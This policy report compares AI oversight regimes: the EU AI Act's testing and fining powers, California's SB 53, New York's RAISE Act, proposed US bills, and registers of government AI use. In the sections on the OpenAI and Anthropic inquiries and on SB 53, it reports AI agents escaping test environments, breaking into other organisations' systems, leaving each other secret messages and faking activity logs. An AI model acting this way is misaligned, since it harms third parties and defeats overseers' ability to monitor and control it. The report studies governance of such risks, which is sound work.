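The European Union has legal powers over AI developers that AISI lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from a company, test its model, ask it to withdraw the model, and fine it if it refuses. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models on its behalf. The rules governing these powers are public, so anyone can look up many of the kinds of details that the White House withheld about its own framework. But the Commission doesn't have to publish what it finds when it tests a model, and outsiders know little about its first inquiries.

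### Models and risks under the AI Act

The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The Commission can add other models based on criteria in the Act, such as benchmark results and the number of users.

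A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, and it can argue that the model is an exception. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, versions that a company develops from the same initial training run count as one model. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

These rules settle most of De Mooy's questions about which models a review covers. However, a developer can't tell from them whether the AI Office will test its model, because the Office can choose among all the models above the threshold.

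The Act covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409, which mentions only cyber capabilities. Besides cyberattacks, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists models that escape human control, models that manipulate people, violations of fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

Developers do the routine testing themselves. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking the safeguards, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

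### What developers send to the AI Office and what they publish

The Act states these duties in a few lines. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta refused in 2025.

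The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company assesses risks, how much risk it accepts and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. For each model, the company also writes a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough to release.

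| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Within five business days of the company adopting or updating it | A summary, in some cases |
| Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | A summary of the results and safeguards, in some cases |
| Serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach) | Nothing required |
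| Detailed records of tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing required |

The AI Office receives the first two documents with almost no redactions. A company has to publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It can also skip the summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Each company makes these judgements first, so two companies with similar models could publish very different amounts.

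Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

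The low scores on risk tolerance matter for the European system because the code leaves each company to define its own levels of acceptable risk. The AI Office can reject a definition as inadequate, but the code doesn't commit the office to publishing a figure of its own. The standard behind the scores is demanding for a young industry, and a company may be more careful in practice than its written framework suggests. The unredacted frameworks may also be more precise than the ones Stelling and colleagues read, though only the AI Office can check this.

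### From a request for documents to a fine

An investigation can start when a business that builds products on a model complains about the model's developer. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission has also opened confidential channels for companies' employees and for users. The AI Office can then hold an informal "structured dialogue" in which the company can explain its tests and safeguards.

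The first formal step is a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can test a model if the documents aren't enough. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, without showing that the documents were insufficient, especially after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. The panel is a group of outside experts who can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model. Before either kind of test, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel can also prompt the Office to request information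 that the panel needs for its own work.

The Commission had expected these alerts to help it monitor models during the year before it could enforce the rules, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But it appointed the panel only on June 1, 2026, two months before that year ended, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) shows. Its 60 members, most of them academics, serve for two years. The Commission publishes their names, biographies and declarations of interest, but they have signed confidentiality declarations, so the public can check their identities more easily than the advice they give the AI Office.

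*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure for testing. The Commission adopted it on July 20, after a public consultation on the draft, and it took effect on August 10, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers did.

Under these rules, the Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training), and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, or more. It must state in its decision what access it needs and by when.

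The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the company could read the test questions in its own logs and train later models on them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It normally chooses them through an open call, but it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It has to consider whether an expert has shared owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A company can object to an expert it considers unqualified or insufficiently independent, and the Commission can end the appointment if the company proves its case.

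Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request, after an evaluation, that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The evaluation must raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission can use it to request that the company reduce that risk. The company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding.

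The Commission can fine a company that ignores one of these requests. The limit is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

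Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file, except for the Commission's internal papers, if they agree not to share it. The company can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

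The Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening such proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. "Serious damage" is vague, but it gives a company something to prepare its arguments around. By contrast, the US Commerce Department had published no criteria for suspending models when it made Anthropic suspend two in June.

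Compared with a complete assessment plan, the European rules are strong on legal authority, access, consequences and means of challenge, but weakest on methods and timing. The implementing regulation does not list tests or define what score would count as a bad result. It also sets no deadline for starting or finishing an evaluation and does not require a test before release. Developers therefore cannot tell from the rules whether or when the AI Office will test their next models.

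The Office may not have the staff to test every model. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety earlier in 2026. AISI has well over twice as many technical staff, although the Office could bring in outside experts. A small office has a good reason to choose its targets as problems arise, but it could still publish how it sets its priorities.

The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, or a yearly count of the models it has tested. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions and the platforms to publish reports on their own risks. Lawmakers could copy those duties into the AI Act without revealing any test questions.

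### The confidentiality rule and requests for documents

Article 78 of the Act limits what officials can reveal. The Commission and everyone else who applies the Act must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*. They must protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between the authorities.

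The confidentiality rule mainly protects information that officials collect from companies. If the AI Office wrote its own general plan stating which risks it would test for this year, the plan would contain little such information. The Office could argue that publishing the plan would harm its investigations. That is plausible for a surprise test of a particular model, but much less so for a list of priorities. Officials can also issue public warnings despite the rule.

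Article 78 also requires officials to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This reduces the damage if someone breaks into the AI Office's systems, but it could make the Office harder to scrutinise later, because the evidence behind a decision may no longer exist when a researcher asks for it several years afterwards.

EU citizens and residents can request the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to FOIA. Officials have 15 working days to reply and can extend the deadline once by another 15. If they refuse, the requester can ask them to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions treat the public. The Ombudsman can recommend that the Commission release a document but can't order it to.

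The regulation has three groups of exceptions that matter here:

- Officials must refuse access if disclosure would harm public security, defence or international relations, however strong the public interest in the document.
- They must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, legal proceedings, or inspections and investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing the document.
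- They can withhold internal papers that would seriously undermine their decision-making, again unless the public interest is stronger.

Officials must release the parts of a document that no exception covers, but the courts have made investigation files hard to obtain. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a German energy company asked for the Commission's file on a price-fixing cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume, without examining every document, that releasing such a file would harm the investigation and the companies' commercial interests. The requester then had to show why that presumption did not apply to a particular document.

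The Commission could argue for the same presumption in an AI case, because its AI rules also set detailed limits on access to the file. The argument would be weaker for a general testing plan that was not part of an investigation. A member of the public is therefore more likely to obtain the AI Office's general testing methods than its file on one company.

### The inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

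The first test of these powers came in the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. JURIST reports that both companies informed EU officials. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but outsiders can't check whether the companies met that deadline because nobody has to publish the reports.

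By late August the Commission had begun sending requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission gave the same figure on September 1, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

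Other accounts suggest that the security questions went to a smaller group. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said officials had not contacted every provider because they were already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not identify the recipients.

Virkkunen gave more detail in October, though she still named no companies. On October 9 she told a special meeting of the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission had called the meeting to discuss loss of control over models. Five days later, in a speech in Dublin, she said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the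 security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

The names came from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reported on the day of the Dublin speech that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that story, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

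Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said officials also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. In response, a Commission spokesperson confirmed both companies' names but did not confirm the planned investigations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

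The official record covers the requests, their general subjects and, since December, two of the recipients. It does not include the questions, the answers or a decision to open proceedings. None of these accounts mentions the AI Office testing either company's models, so the Commission appears to have used only its power to ask for information.

The case may depend on whether the Act applies to such incidents. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told the press in October that this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might nevertheless have failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

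The Act gives some support to that second reading, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its release and use. A company could hardly do that while ignoring its own tests. But the duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the lawyers could reply that an unreleased model isn't yet covered. The answer could therefore differ between the companies if one was testing a model it had already released.

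OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on August 2. The company could argue that the Commission can't fine it for something it did before that date, even though its duties already applied. That argument would not protect a company that gave misleading answers to the requests, because it would have given them after August 2.

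## Frontier AI laws in the US states and bills in Congress

In California, much as in Brussels, the Hugging Face break-in raised the question of whether an AI safety law covers an accident inside a company's own tests. In August 2026 a California official said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI. The California and New York laws require companies to publish a good deal about how they assess risks, but require much less of the state governments.

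### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, neither of which SB 53 requires.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting a training run in two. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

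The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a hacker closely supervises the model, even though cyberattacks are the main concern of Executive Order 14409.

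| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, covering risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers | Large developers, with a review every year | The public |
| Basic report on each new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All covered developers, by the time of release | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers, as part of the same report | The public |
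| Summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers, within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

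Companies decide how much detail to give. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Companies can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The White House could have followed the same rule when it withheld its testing framework, instead of waiting until it was sued to give its reasons.

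The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads the public, or breaks its own framework. That maximum is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest such developer, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

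Californians can't use the state's Public Records Act to obtain incident reports, summaries of internal risks or reports from employees. The legislature worried that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption doesn't mention documents written by the state, so a resident could still request records of how the Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports, although officials might refuse under another exemption.

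### The break-in that California did not count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

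This is easy to accept for the first three kinds, because nobody has reported a death, an injury or catastrophic damage from the break-in. The fourth is less clear, because about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the exclusion may not apply. However, officials could argue that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. If they published their reasoning, developers would have a better idea of what to report next time.

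The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside researchers investigate. The company limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation, which could go further.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

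### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

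According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. A company can therefore write one set of public documents for both states.

New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

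New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office will enforce some of the duties on large developers and can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. The attorney general will enforce other duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can also write its own rules. These could specify what a good risk assessment contains, which neither state's law does in any detail.

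### What the states must disclose about their own work

From January 1, 2027, California agencies owe the legislature three reports a year:

- The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.
- The attorney general must summarise the reports received from employees of AI companies.
- The Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

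The first two reports must combine and anonymise the information. SB 53 requires the agencies to send the reports to the legislature but doesn't separately require them to publish the reports online. However, California keeps a public register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, so anyone can see when an agency has missed a deadline. The entry for another SB 53 report, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, gives the due date and has a space for a link to the finished document.

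The incident summary may reveal little. If the Office of Emergency Services keeps to its view of the OpenAI break-in, the first summary could list few or no incidents, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the year it covers that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The office may also have to remove many details to keep companies anonymous, because so few build frontier models.

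The review of definitions is closer to an assessment plan, because it concerns which models the rules cover. The Department of Technology has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. De Mooy asks for the same kind of predictability in federal reviews. But SB 53's definitions determine which companies must file documents, not which models the state will test, because the law does not provide for state testing.

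When she signed the RAISE Act, New York's governor said a new office would assess large developers and issue yearly reports. Those reports could be more useful than California's if the office explains its methods as well as its conclusions.

Neither state has to publish much about what it will do with a worrying report. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises state AI laws for not specifying what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence companies must keep. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident that a developer reports, but sets no deadline for the review and no standard for judging the developer's response. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they don't have to.

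In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state approve independent organisations to check AI systems for safety. The state's criteria for choosing them are due by May 1, 2027, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Developers don't have to hire one, but a court can consider an audit if someone later sues over harm. A second law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029.

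Newsom then asked for stronger proposals. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security. The order led to an 85-page report in November, which the state published in full. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving this to companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

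These proposals would require California to write down much of what an assessment plan contains, including the standards and the consequences of failing to meet them. At least the companies would have to receive the details, because they can't comply with standards they haven't seen. The three main proposals don't require the state to publish test results, though legislators could easily add that requirement. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom planned a further executive order in December to help agencies prepare for new AI safety bills before they pass.

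### How much companies disclose

SB 53 relies on companies' own frameworks, so its value depends on how specific those frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues examined this before the law took effect and gave twelve companies low scores, which are also relevant to the EU's system. They made 780 judgements and published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. It came to 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them.

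| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is useful evidence against the objection that the standard is unrealistic, because at least one company had already made each commitment counted in the ceiling. A single company might still struggle to adopt them all at once, and the gap between the ceiling and 100% could reflect methods that nobody has developed yet.

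Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. Some measured their risks against those of competitors, so standards could fall across the whole industry without any company breaking its promise.

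Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on whether they contained a commitment, not on how good it was or whether the company kept it. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the risk management framework they drew their criteria from, so another team might have chosen different criteria.

The findings point to a weakness in SB 53. The law fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which could encourage vague language, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause than a promise to pause at a stated test score. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days.

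In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early and may expose the public to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies choose and disclose their safety practices, and government bodies check their claims.

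Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step but find that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, more information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. They argue that early choices about which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency will shape how the state manages risks for years. The state could publish these choices without revealing any company's secrets.

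Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this criticism. It doesn't give the state a right to inspect a company or test its models, so for now California mostly has to trust companies to comply. The November proposals for compulsory independent testing would change that.

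Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. The report discloses that one of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Bills and proposals in Congress

Federal legislators have proposed more testing by government than either state requires, but they have paid little attention to what the government would publish.

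On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under their bill, the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that refused to take part could not release its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did.

The bill would put several parts of an assessment plan into public law, including the models covered, the agency in charge and the penalty for refusing. However, it calls for classified testing. The department would give developers reports on their own models and send Congress its recommendations for permanent oversight, but the bill doesn't require it to publish its methods or results. Companies would still learn more from the bill's public threshold than from the classified one in Executive Order 14409.

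Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has supported both voluntary and binding standards for AI. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill by Republican Senator Todd Young that would give NIST's AI center a legal basis and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. In October she proposed binding standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST would write the standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance.

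Cantwell's principles would make developers disclose their risks and safeguards to the public and report safety incidents, but they place no similar duty on the government's testers. A committee aide suggested that officials with national security expertise could test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. That division might make disclosure easier, since outside groups may have fewer classified methods to protect.

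On September 24, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced a narrower bipartisan bill that, like the state laws, concerns what AI companies disclose. It would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

| Proposal | Role of government | What government would make public | Progress |
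|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department tests models | The threshold, but not the methods or results | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Young–Cantwell bill | NIST's AI center writes voluntary standards | Testing standards | Introduced, as S. 3952 |
| Cantwell's principles | NIST writes standards; government and outside groups test models | Safety standards, with no stated duty to publish results | Released in October 2026 without legislative text |
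| Coons–Britt bill | The Federal Trade Commission enforces disclosure | No announced duty to publish an assessment plan | Announced in September 2026 |

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, is working on a separate AI bill without Cantwell's involvement. Cantwell's side has not settled on penalties. The committee aide said they would be worked out in negotiations and could be civil or criminal.

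### Whether Congress should override the state laws

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard that would deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". A single law could make companies' reports easier for researchers to compare. A federal agency could also check claims about weapons risks against classified information that state officials may not have.

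A developer can publish the same framework and model reports in California and New York, so the patchwork of state laws complicates disclosure less than it might, at least between those two states. The deadlines for reporting incidents do differ. Broader agreement may be difficult. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments disagree on key definitions and on which models and companies to cover, and that such details have often held up legislation.

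Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes making SB 53 the national standard because it considers the law too weak. If Congress copied it and barred states from going further, California could not add the compulsory testing it proposed in November. AEI views laws like SB 53 more favourably, arguing that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

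The public would lose the most if Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own disclosure duties. Companies could stop publishing frameworks, and state agencies might never produce the yearly reports due to start in January 2027. Congress could avoid this by replacing each state duty only when an equivalent federal one takes effect. California already lets federal rules replace its own for incident reports if the federal rules are at least as strict.

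## Public registers of the government's own AI systems

California agencies' first annual reports under SB 53 are due in January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the state will meet its own reporting duties. Older rules give a better idea of how governments treat duties to disclose their own work. Since a 2020 order, US federal agencies have had to list the AI systems they use, and British government departments have had a similar duty since 2024. Compliance was poor at first in both countries and improved as central offices followed up with departments and set deadlines.

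### What US agencies must list

Near the end of his first term, President Trump created the American duty to publish a register with *Executive Order 13960* (2020). It required each agency to prepare a yearly inventory of its "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI, including planned ones, and to publish it within 120 days of finishing it. The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research, and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors. Like Executive Order 14409, it gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

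Congress put the duty into law two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the detailed instructions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their inventories by December 22, 2025, and post them by January 28, 2026, at the same address on each agency's website.

An agency must list AI systems that are in development, on trial, in full use or recently retired. For 20 routine uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, the agency usually only has to confirm that it has them. OMB tells officials to include a system if they are unsure. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so, which lets readers distinguish it from an agency that ignored the rule.

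Agencies state on the form what problem a system solves, who supplied it and what data went into it. For "high-impact" systems in full use, OMB adds nine questions about risk, including whether the agency tested the system beforehand and whether anyone reviewed it independently. Most of the nine are multiple choice, so a reader can learn that an agency tested a system but not how, or how well the system performed.

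Agencies can withhold information that falls under the FOIA exemptions, but they have to publish the rest of the entry. OMB also forbids them to hide a system to conceal inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to "prevent embarrassment". If officials waive a safety requirement for a system they keep off the public list, they must still publish how many such systems there are and how many requirements they waived for each.

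### How well US agencies have complied

Early compliance was weak. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*, a Stanford University white paper, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2022) looked for public evidence that officials had carried out each requirement in two executive orders (Executive Order 13960 and an earlier order on American leadership in AI) and the AI in Government Act. They found such evidence for fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements, and roughly half or more of the agencies they checked had not published an inventory.

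This method misses anything agencies did privately, so the true share of completed tasks may have been higher. But when an agency was required to publish something, a lack of public evidence means it failed to do so.

A year later, when most large agencies had an inventory, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies against the requirements in federal guidance. It told 15 of them to add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. In all, it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB.

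The lists have grown quickly since. At 11 agencies that GAO reviewed again in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the number of reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the latest complete inventory, which OMB released on April 14, 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, and 1,818 of them were in full use or on trial.

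It is unclear how much of this growth reflects better compliance, because agencies were also adopting more AI. Sources also disagree on the size of the increase. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69%, which is consistent with the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The 1,757 figure probably comes from the first release in December 2024, before OMB had added late entries.

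Brookings also finds that agencies report on themselves, that some offices don't know what to include, and that the lists are hard to compare between years. One reason is that OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left out systems' identification numbers. OMB's 2025 rules still let agencies delete those numbers from the public version. When a system disappears from the list, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the agency retired it, renamed it or merged it with another.

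Some agencies also publish late. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) dates its first release to February 10, 13 days after the deadline. OMB's instructions set no penalty for late publication. The delay did little harm for a list of systems the agency was already using or planning, but 13 days would be a large part of a 30-day model review.

### What British departments must publish

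The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each algorithmic tool and publish on a central government website. The government introduced it in November 2021, the year after an algorithm for estimating school exam grades caused a national scandal. The standard was voluntary until February 6, 2024, when it became compulsory for government departments.

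The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers a tool if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if members of the public interact with it directly. A system that scores people's eligibility for benefits or a chatbot on a government website needs a record, but an assistant that summarises internal meetings doesn't. Departments have to publish the record once a tool reaches the trial stage, so unlike American agencies, they don't have to disclose tools in development.

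The duty extends to agencies and other public bodies that serve the public directly, but not to organisations outside the UK's Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies. It covers the Ministry of Defence, whereas the US Defense Department is exempt from the inventory.

Officials decide what to leave out by imagining that someone has requested the full record under that act. They remove whatever they could lawfully refuse to release, but the government prefers them to describe a sensitive detail more broadly instead of deleting it. If they leave a field empty, the government recommends marking it "EXEMPT" and giving the reason. They can withhold a whole record only in rare cases, such as when admitting that a tool exists would endanger security.

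The government is stricter about commercial secrets. Companies that want to sell such tools to public bodies "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and officials should tell them so when inviting bids.

### The slow growth of the UK register

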